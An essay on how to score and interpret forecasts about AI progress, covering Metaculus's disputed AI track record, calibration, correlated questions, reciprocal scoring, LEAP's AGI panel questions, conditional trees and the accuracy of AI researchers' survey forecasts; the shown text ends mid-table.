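Scores on questions that can resolve early need one more correction. Metaculus's example is whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, and most questions about AI milestones have the same form. Such a question can resolve early only as yes. If the average covered only the days until resolution, forecasters could raise their scores by forecasting almost 100% at first and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore averages over the whole planned period and gives the days after an early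 resolution a score of zero, which on its scale is the score for a 50% forecast.

### Was Metaculus's AI record "near chance"?

In March 2023, Vasco Grilo reported in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* that the Metaculus community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on yes/no questions in the site's artificial intelligence category, against 0.126 on all questions. Grilo described the AI forecasts as performing "close to randomly", since always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

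In May, Metaculus replied that this result came from a small subset of its AI questions. It analysed every resolved question in any of four AI categories. It scored both the community prediction and the Metaculus Prediction, a combined forecast that gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%. For the numeric questions, it rescaled each range to 0–1, which makes the CRPS roughly comparable to a Brier score.

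| Questions | Score | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes/no | Brier | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 (always 50%) |
| 88 numeric | CRPS | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 (even spread over the range) |

Grilo (2023), *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, had already reported a similar score, 0.210, from a wider set of 64 questions. The two sides therefore roughly agreed on the score but disagreed about how good it is.

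That depends partly on the baseline, the mechanical forecast with which people are compared. The community's score on yes/no questions was 17% lower than the score for always saying 50%. But if "no" is the more common answer, a forecaster can beat that baseline without knowing anything about a particular question. In the category that Grilo first examined, 36.5% of the yes/no questions had resolved as yes, and giving 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237. Nobody could have known that percentage in advance, though. Grilo also tested a rule that used only the questions already resolved when each new one opened, and it scored 0.248 on the wider set.

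On numeric questions the community's score was 44% below the baseline, but the baseline was weak. It spreads probability evenly across a range that the question's writer chooses. If that range is far too wide, almost any sensible forecast beats the baseline. Metaculus calls this kind of baseline "pretty easy to beat" in its notes on the scoring system. For questions about benchmark scores, a fairer baseline would be a forecast that the recent trend continues.

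Question difficulty also affects Brier scores. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability q has an expected score of q(1 − q), the last term in the proof above. That is 0.05 for an event with a 5% chance and 0.21 for one with a 30% chance. Metaculus noted that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore score worse than 0.207 on questions with true probabilities between 30% and 70%, and suspected that AI questions are harder than most. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) drew the same conclusion from Grilo's figures. But the scores alone can't show whether the AI questions were harder or the forecasters were worse at them.

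Metaculus avoids this problem for individual forecasters with a peer score, which compares each person's log score with everyone else's on the same question. If the two Olympiad forecasts had been the only ones, the experts would have received +132 points and the superforecasters −132. But a peer score can't measure how well a whole community understands AI, because the average peer score across all forecasters is always zero.

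### Calibration

Metaculus also defended its record by checking its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It grouped similar forecasts and compared them with the share of questions in each group that resolved as yes. Because the small number of questions made these shares uncertain, Metaculus drew a 50% confidence interval around each one. About half the intervals included perfect calibration, as expected from a well-calibrated forecaster. Metaculus then simulated a perfectly calibrated community on the 64 questions, and the community scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

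A forecaster can be calibrated and know almost nothing. Someone who gives 36% to every question in a set where 36% resolve as yes is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.23. Metaculus was therefore wrong to argue that nobody can conclude that the forecasts are near chance if the data can't rule out perfect calibration.

A forecaster who knows more can be worse calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, one for each of 100 cardinals, asking whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This second forecaster is worse calibrated, because one in five of the favourites became pope and the forecasts implied one in ten. But the second forecaster has the better Brier score and is much more useful to anyone who wants to know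 who will win.

Pooling different kinds of questions can also hide errors. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a separate set of questions about AI progress from Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no overall bias in the Metaculus Prediction, because opposite errors on different types of question had cancelled out. It had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. He also found that the forecasts only narrowly beat spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

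### Why AI questions are not independent

As a rough calculation, suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 64 yes/no questions, giving each a probability of either 29% or 71%. The expected Brier score would be about 0.207, with a standard error of about 0.024. That is about 1.8 standard errors below 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, so it would be fairly good evidence that the forecaster knew something.

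However, this calculation treats the 64 questions as independent, and so did Metaculus's simulation. AI questions often share causes. A single new model can set records in mathematics, programming and science in the same week, and a forecaster who did not expect it will be wrong on all three. If the scores on any two questions have an average correlation of ρ, then n questions carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

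effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five benchmarks with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent questions. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, because at that correlation the effective number of independent questions stays below two.

Metaculus's questions also covered laws, funding and company strategy, so their average correlation was probably much lower than 0.5. But even a correlation of 0.05 would make the 64 questions only as informative as 15 independent ones. The standard error would double to 0.048, which is larger than the gap to 0.25. The yes/no questions therefore give some evidence against "near chance", but how strong it is depends on a correlation that neither side estimated.

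Shared causes also distort rankings of forecasters. Paleka and colleagues describe a contest to predict a long series of coin flips, in which a hidden first flip decides whether all the later ones have a two-thirds chance of heads or of tails. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and has an expected log score of 0.69 per flip (lower is better). Two others each assume one of the two biases, and their expected score is 0.64 if right and 0.87 if wrong. These two do worse on average, but in a long contest one of them almost always wins.

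Similarly, if AI advances unusually fast during a one-year forecasting contest, the winner is likely to be someone who predicted fast progress on everything, whether from insight or luck. A single "pace of progress" multiplier can summarise a long list of such forecasts because they depend so much on a shared cause.

The best remedy is to score people over several separate periods, with new forecasts each time. Metaculus gives closely related questions less weight in its tournaments. When it first tried ranking people by average peer score, the leaders had answered fewer than five questions. To stop lucky forecasters from topping the rankings, it now adds imaginary questions with a score of zero for anyone who has answered fewer than 40.

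### Which questions count, and who grades them

The choice of questions can affect a track record as much as the forecasts do. Grilo's figures for the community prediction ranged from 0.203 to 0.234 depending on the AI category, so a critic and a defender could each cite the category that suited them. Graders can prevent this by choosing the questions before they look at the results.

Writing questions after the events is worse, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One question that researchers generated from news articles asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. Hardly anyone would have asked that in advance, so the question itself suggests the answer is yes. When Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions, without giving it any news, it answered more than 80% of the yes/no questions correctly.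 Writing AI questions from a list of the year's breakthroughs would create the same problem and make cautious forecasters look foolish.

A subtler error is to count only the questions that have already resolved. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gave a 40% chance to each of 100 AI milestones happening by 2030, and that 40 of them will happen. By 2026, perhaps 25 have happened, and those are the only questions that have resolved, all as yes. The forecaster seems to have badly underestimated AI progress, with a Brier score of 0.36. When the other 75 questions resolve in 2030, the score will be 0.24 and the forecaster will prove perfectly calibrated. Counting early in this way makes any forecaster look too pessimistic about progress. Graders can avoid the error by including only questions whose deadlines have passed.

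People who grade their own forecasts have an interest in the result. Three people who worked for Metaculus wrote its reply, and a reader who noted the conflict of interest asked for the data and code. They pointed the reader to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code, which they described as messy. Independent checks matter because Metaculus's own figures do not all match. In April, Grilo took a score of 0.160 for the Metaculus Prediction on 64 AI questions from figures the site provided, but Metaculus's reply in May gave 0.182 for the same number of questions.

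Outside graders make debatable judgements too. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* changed its verdicts on two milestones, one about the video game *StarCraft*, after a reader sent comments and sources. The experts' Brier score got worse, and the grader described the conclusion as the same but slightly weaker. The reader could challenge the original verdicts because the grader had published a verdict for each milestone.

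## How can one ask about things that no measurement settles?

No test score can settle some of the most important questions about AI. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which produced the Olympiad forecasts above, asked participants for the probability that humans would be extinct by 2100. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave 6% and the median superforecaster 1%. Nobody can score these forecasts before 2100, because survival can't be confirmed until then and extinction would leave no one to do the scoring.

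Other questions would be hard to settle even with unlimited time. People disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. And nobody can fully check a forecast of a law's effects, because the country either passes the law or doesn't, so we can't observe both outcomes.

Forecasters have two main ways around these problems. They can settle a question by what a group of people later judge or forecast, which is called intersubjective resolution, or they can look for questions that resolve sooner and whose answers would change the long-run forecast.

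### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed scoring forecasters against each other:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records.
2. They split the forecasters into two teams that can't communicate.
3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organisers pay each forecaster more the closer that prediction is to the other team's median.

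Suppose the question is about 2100 and the other team's median is 12%. Within days, a forecaster who said 15% gets a squared error of 0.0009, and one who said 40% gets 0.078.

The method relies on each forecaster expecting the other team to be skilled and careful, and so guessing that its answer will be whatever careful work suggests is true. But forecasters could agree on a lazy answer instead. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too, assuming that everyone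 who does it reaches the same answer.

The main objection is that the method rewards people for predicting a shared error. In the researchers' model, a forecaster puts a weight α on being right and a weight π on winning the prize. Her best answer is then

(α × her own estimate + π × her guess at the other team's answer) / (α + π)

If she has no reason to think the other team is biased, she expects its estimate to match her own and reports what she believes. But if she thinks the true probability is 30%, expects the other team to say 10%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will say 14%. If she shares the other team's bias, the scoring will not reveal the bias.

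Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from each other. The superforecasters' Olympiad forecast shows that this is less reassuring for AI than for elections.

Private information raises a similar problem, because a forecaster gains nothing from a fact that the other team doesn't know. The researchers propose large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. If the fact is more obscure and each person has a 1% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it rises to 61%. The researchers also suggest keeping team membership anonymous, so that friends on opposite teams can't agree on their answers.

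### Two tests of the method

Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, they randomly assigned 1,284 members of the public to three groups and asked them to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They offered $100 prizes to the five people in one group whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes, and to the five in another whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, they drew the five winners at random.

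The researchers measured each person's error relative to the control group's average, so lower scores are better. The median was −0.53 for people rewarded for matching the outcomes, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the superforecasters and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, but both did significantly better than the control group.

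A second measure used each person's whole range of estimates, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. On that measure, the people rewarded for matching the outcomes did slightly better than those rewarded for matching the superforecasters (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03). This result is hard to interpret because the measure adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome, which favours people who give too narrow a range. The experiment also provides little evidence about forecasts for 2050 or 2100, since every question resolved within four weeks.

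The second study used reciprocal scoring for its intended purpose. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19. They then predicted deaths under each of eleven policies and two combinations of them, assuming the government acted immediately. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 that year, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to prevent the fewest.

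The correlation shows that the teams agreed, which the scoring rewarded, but their forecasts of total deaths were too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring may not have caused these errors, since other projections for 2020 were similar, but it could not have exposed them.

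Later research supported the forecasters' view that banning large gatherings had little effect, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The researchers note that the order they described to the forecasters was stricter than most real ones. Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

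*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes scores on reciprocal questions as a "silver standard", to be used alongside the gold standard of real outcomes. It recommends pairing every long-run question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some feedback immediately and researchers can compare the two scores once the outcome is known.

### Who decides whether AGI exists?

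The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, but one of them also relied on a named judge. It asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. After the tournament, participants also answered an unscored survey that asked directly for the probability of AGI by 2070. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the medians:

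| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AGI by 2070, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 13% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 25% |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 20% |

All three groups gave a higher probability to Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050 than to AGI existing by 2070. The survey's definition may explain part of the gap, since it required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, and Bostrom might use a less demanding definition. More people also answered the survey question, including 23 AI experts, compared with only five who forecast Bostrom's verdict.

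The standard deviation of the superforecasters' estimates for the Bostrom question fell by 42% during the tournament, while that of the five AI experts' estimates roughly tripled. Since reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, the superforecasters' convergence is not evidence that they were right.

A single judge may also die or lose interest. Bostrom was born in 1973, so a question about his opinion in 2100 needs a rule for replacing him. A question from the Forecasting Research Institute's later work on AI risk asks whether the researcher Joe Carlsmith will be at least 90% confident by 2030 that a particular kind of advanced AI exists. If he is unavailable, a panel of experts will decide.

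Some question writers rely on what AI companies announce. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved as no. Such questions are easy to settle, but a company may have commercial or legal reasons to make the claim early or late. Outside judges can apply their own definitions. In August 2025, the consultancy Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It later declared in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that AGI, by that definition, already existed.

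The Forecasting Research Institute uses a panel instead. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. The definition has two parts:

- A commercially available AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each one.
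- Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panellists also forecast the year in which this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

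The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that the panel agrees before 2100, which experts thought only 80% likely. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The forecasts are also about when a majority will recognise AGI, which could be years after a company builds it. A footnote to the same post uses a different test, describing AGI as AI that outperforms the best humans on most non-physical tasks.

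### The LEAP scenario error

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, caused a more serious misunderstanding. It described three scenarios for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for events. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%.

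Both the survey report and the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025, two readers objected that a share of the panel is not a probability.

Suppose three experts all answer 23%:

- Ana is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway.
- Ben sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, he expects 95% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, and otherwise 5%. His average is 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 5% = 23%.
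- Carla sees a 40% chance of rapid progress, but thinks it would be hard to recognise. She expects 50% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 5% otherwise. Her average is 0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 5% = 23%.

The same answer is therefore compatible with a 0%, 20% or 40% chance of rapid progress. A share is sure to equal the probability only if forecasters expect the whole panel to choose the rapid scenario when progress is rapid and nobody to choose it otherwise.

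The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the average. Under absolute error, Ben should have answered 5%, because he thinks that share is the most likely. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one panellist later said he had misread the question. The report's wording can therefore be corrected, but nobody can tell which question each panellist was answering.

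By early December, the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It had also agreed to clarify that the question was about which scenario would match best, since a scenario can be the closest of the three without coming true.

Members of the LEAP team defended the question itself. They wanted to be able to score the forecasts even if people in 2030 disagreed about which scenario had come true. They also argued that the panel's verdict would be more reliable than any one member's. One of the critics suggested asking for both the probability of rapid progress, which nobody can score, and the panel's likely verdict, which LEAP can score. Asking for both would have distinguished Ana, Ben and Carla. The 2026 question about AGI is clearer because it asks for the probability of a majority verdict, though this still differs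 from the probability that AGI will exist.

### Conditional trees

Forecasters can look for events in the next few years that would change their minds about 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a method for finding such events. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. Then they asked for events that were at least 10% likely by an earlier date and would raise that probability a lot. They repeated this for later dates to build a sequence of warning signs, and turned the results into 75 questions with full resolution criteria.

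They ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), which is how much a forecaster expects to learn about the long-run question from the answer to the early one. Let u be the forecaster's current probability for the long-run event. If an early event has probability c, and the forecaster would move to a if it happened and to b if it didn't, then:

VOI = c × D(a, u) + (1 − c) × D(b, u)

D(x, u) = x ln(x/u) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − u))

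D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. VOI is also how much the forecaster expects their log score on the long-run question to improve. To compare people who start from different probabilities, the researchers divide each person's VOI by the VOI of being told the long-run answer.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to some AI disaster by 2100, and considers three possible events before 2030:

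| Early event | Chance of event | Disaster risk if it happens | Disaster risk if not | VOI | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a serious accident | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.044 | 14% |
| AI takes over a small country | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 0.008 | 2.4% |
| A benchmark score passes 90% | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.0006 | 0.2% |

The takeover would change the forecast most, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is less useful than asking about the accident. The benchmark question has the most uncertain answer of the three, but that answer would barely change the forecast.

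McCaslin and colleagues had eight superforecasters rate 13 of the new questions and ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The best popular question scored 0.28% and asked whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (getting AI that is far more capable than people to act as intended).

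So even the best warning sign would leave about 94% of the uncertainty in place. The comparison also favours the new questions because, unlike the platforms' questions, they were written to be informative about extinction. The exact ratios are unreliable, since only eight forecasters made these difficult judgements about rare events. VOI also relies on people's predictions of how they would change their minds. The researchers suggest checking those predictions when the questions start to resolve in 2030.

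In August 2024 the institute opened some of this work to the public. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has ten questions, including the one about extinction, four of the most informative warning signs, and four conditional pairs that link those signs to extinction.

### Why a conditional probability is not a causal effect

The researchers allowed a conditional tree to include events that help predict the outcome without causing it. A smoke alarm, for example, is a good sign of a fire, but removing the alarm won't prevent one. Predicting what a policy would do requires a causal forecast, which conditional questions don't directly provide.

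Karger and colleagues give the example of a mask mandate. A forecaster may be convinced that a mandate would save lives and still predict more deaths if the government introduces one than if it doesn't, because governments are most likely to introduce mandates when a pandemic is severe.

The same could happen with a law that requires a licence to train the largest AI models. Suppose a forecaster believes the following:

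| AI progress | Probability | Chance that the law passes | Risk of a major accident with the law | Risk without the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Slow | 50% | 10% | 2% | 4% |

The law reduces the risk whether progress is fast or slow. But if it passes, progress is probably fast, so the forecaster's probability of an accident is 17% if the law passes and 12% if it doesn't. A politician who took the difference as the law's effect would conclude that licences make accidents more likely. To find the actual effect, the forecaster must hold the chances of fast and slow progress at 50% each in both cases. The risk is then 11% with the law and 17% without it.

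One remedy is to ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. The COVID-19 study used this wording, which stops forecasters from treating the policy's adoption as evidence about the state of the world. No observed outcome can settle such a question, so the researchers needed reciprocal scoring to reward the answers.

Another remedy is to add more conditions. In the licence example, asking separately about fast and slow progress would be enough. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that real cases may involve many such factors, and ten yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations. That is too many for people to forecast, but an AI system could forecast them fairly cheaply. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

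The forecaster must also choose the right factors to hold constant. If the law prevents accidents by reducing the number of large models, comparing only cases with the same number of models would hide the law's effect.

Researchers would need to run history twice to test causal forecasts directly. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is doing this with *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's true effect and compare it with the forecasts. The game is much simpler than the real world, but the results may still show how much less accurate forecasters are on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones.

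## How accurate were AI researchers in the large surveys?

The longest record of AI researchers' forecasts comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Respondents estimate when AI will be able to do particular tasks and when it will be able to do everything people do. Enough time has passed to check many of the estimates about particular tasks.

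### Whom the survey asked

For the first wave, in 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues emailed 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The 2022 wave covered the same two conferences and had 738 respondents. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth wave, which ran in December 2024. Its results came out in 2026.

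Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, including only four of the tasks, so some tasks got as few as 24 answers in 2016. By 2023 each task got around 250.

People who choose to answer a survey may differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are optimistic about the field. The survey's organisers tried to limit this by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague. About 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected human-level AI sooner. Correcting for this difference alone would have made the forecast dates slightly earlier.

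### How three answers become a date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues did, and then average the curves. The combined probability for 2050, for example, is the mean of everyone's probabilities for 2050. Newspapers usually quote the year in which this average reaches 50%.

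A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it often can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) gives the example of a respondent who put the chance within 150 years at 90%, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. But the combined results hardly changed when he used more flexible curves that match every answer exactly.

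How the answers are averaged matters more. If half the researchers give an event a 5% chance by 2080 and the other half give it 95%, the average is 50%, which none of them gave. Adamczewski found a similar split in the 2023 answers about automating every occupation, with one large group near 0% for 2080 and another near 100%. He used the median probability instead of the mean, though he had very low confidence that this was an improvement.

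### The first scoring, after six and a half years

Researchers in the 2016 wave predicted when each of 32 tasks would be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab could build an AI to do it within a year. Levermore (2023) checked which of these tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. To allow for the year of building time, he compared the results with what the researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years.

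The researchers had estimated the years by which AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each task, and Levermore used the median estimates. He rounded each forecast down to the highest of these probabilities whose date had passed. For example, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of AI writing good Python code within three years and a 50% chance within ten, so Levermore counted the forecast at five and a half years as 10%. He also rounded forecasts below 10% up to 10%.

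Levermore judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Some of his verdicts were debatable, and his 90% confidence interval for the number reached was 7 to 15. The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, and Levermore concluded that they had done "a fairly good job".

The score of 0.21 is less impressive than it looks, because a forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance would have matched it. That was the share of tasks that AI had achieved, though nobody could have known it in 2016.

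The researchers did have some idea of which tasks would come first. Levermore tested this by shuffling their forecasts among the tasks, which gave a score of 0.31. He tried only one shuffle, and it was probably unlucky. The average over all possible shuffles of the rounded forecasts is 0.27, which is still clearly worse than the 0.21 for the unshuffled forecasts.

He also tested whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too cautious overall. Their score would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task sooner by the same factor. He took this as slight evidence for trusting their dates on tasks that AI had not yet achieved.

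This evidence is weaker than it seems, because it depends on the rounding. If each probability instead rises in a straight line between the researchers' answers, the actual forecasts score 0.22, the slower version 0.23 and the faster version 0.25. The 32 verdicts therefore hardly distinguish the researchers' dates from dates 50% further away.

### What had happened by late 2026

The early scoring barely tested forecasts for tasks that researchers expected to take decades. Ten years after the survey, some of those forecasts look much worse. The table gives the median answers for four tasks and the median probability that a separate group of respondents gave for ten years ahead. The figures come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

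| Task | Year of 10% chance | Year of 50% chance | Chance by 2026 | Levermore's verdict, 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2031 | 2051 | 5% | Not reached | Almost certainly reached |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2026 | 2066 | 5% | Not reached | Largely reached |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2019 | 2026 | 50% | Reached | Reached |
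| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2018 | 2021–22 | 55% | Not reached | Uncertain |

The Putnam is an annual mathematics contest for university students in the United States and Canada, with very hard questions that have known solutions. The median researcher had not expected AI to have even a 10% chance of matching the best students on it until 2031. By late 2026, little more than a year after reaching the Olympiad gold-medal standard, AI systems had become "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems" (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). A system that can solve problems that defeated professional mathematicians should be able to match those students.

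The full wording of the theorem milestone is more demanding, because it requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and to come up with the theorems as well. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to a large number of open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two of the problems, which he says "could not be farther apart".

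However, people had posed those problems, so the solutions don't show that AI can choose which theorems are worth proving. People also contributed to some of the year's most famous results. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) describes several long-standing problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, as resolved "with substantial help from AI systems". A strict grader might therefore not count the milestone as met. But even on a strict reading, the forecast of a 50% chance by 2066 now looks decades too late.

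The Python forecast was much closer. The task was only to write readable code for something like sorting a list, given a specification and some examples. Levermore judged that AI could do this by February 2023, about three years before the median forecast.

The laundry forecast, by contrast, was too early. Researchers thought it more likely than not that by 2022 a robot would fold clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. Levermore found that none had. Respondents to a later survey, in October 2023, still thought this had not happened, but gave it at least a 50% chance within ten years. Whether a robot has since met that standard is uncertain. The milestone requires a timed comparison with a person, so a video of a robot folding shirts wouldn't be enough to settle it.

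Levermore had already noticed this pattern. By early 2023, AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The number of milestones reached was close to the number expected partly because these errors cancelled out.

The verdict of "fairly good" therefore applies only to roughly how many of the tasks AI would manage in the first few years, not to the longer forecasts or the order of the tasks. The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry about 30 years before AI could match the best Putnam entrants, but the order was probably the reverse.

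Scoring the forecasts at the ten-year mark would require judging all 32 tasks again. If the two mathematics milestones both count as reached, a 5% forecast for each would worsen the average Brier score by 0.056, however good the other 30 forecasts are. But researchers did give these events some chance, and on any long list, a few events with a 5% chance will happen. The two mathematics forecasts are also related, so missing both is little more evidence of poor forecasting than missing one.

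Later waves did not correct the error. Grace and colleagues compared the 18 task forecasts they had published from the 2016 wave with those from 2022 and 2023, and found that 15 had moved to later dates. As recently as December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

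### Asking for a year or a probability

The dates respondents give also depend heavily on how the organisers ask for them. The main long-run question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents give the years by which it will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

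Survey respondents can be asked for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for its probability by a given year. Both answers describe the same curve, so they should agree. In 2016, respondents who named a year put the 50% point 40 years ahead, but those who gave a probability for 40 years ahead said 30%.

Grace and colleagues still found this gap in 2023. The 50% point was 17 years ahead for respondents who named years and 34 years ahead for those who gave probabilities. The survey's published date combines both groups, so asking only one version of the question could have moved it roughly a decade earlier or later.

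The effect is less consistent for narrow tasks. Levermore compared the two versions of the question for ten tasks from the 2016 wave and found that asking for a probability gave later forecasts for five, the same forecast for three and earlier forecasts for two. One of the five was composing a song good enough for the US Top 40. People asked for a year gave it a 50% chance within ten years, while people asked for the probability within ten years gave a median of 27.5%.

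Nobody knows which version gives more accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research, so they gave both equal weight. The completed milestones could help answer this, since each has forecasts from both versions.

### Every task or every occupation

A much larger gap appears in the answers about jobs. Some respondents forecast when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people ("full automation of labour" in the survey). The dates below are the years by which the combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

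| Wave | Respondents in the whole survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
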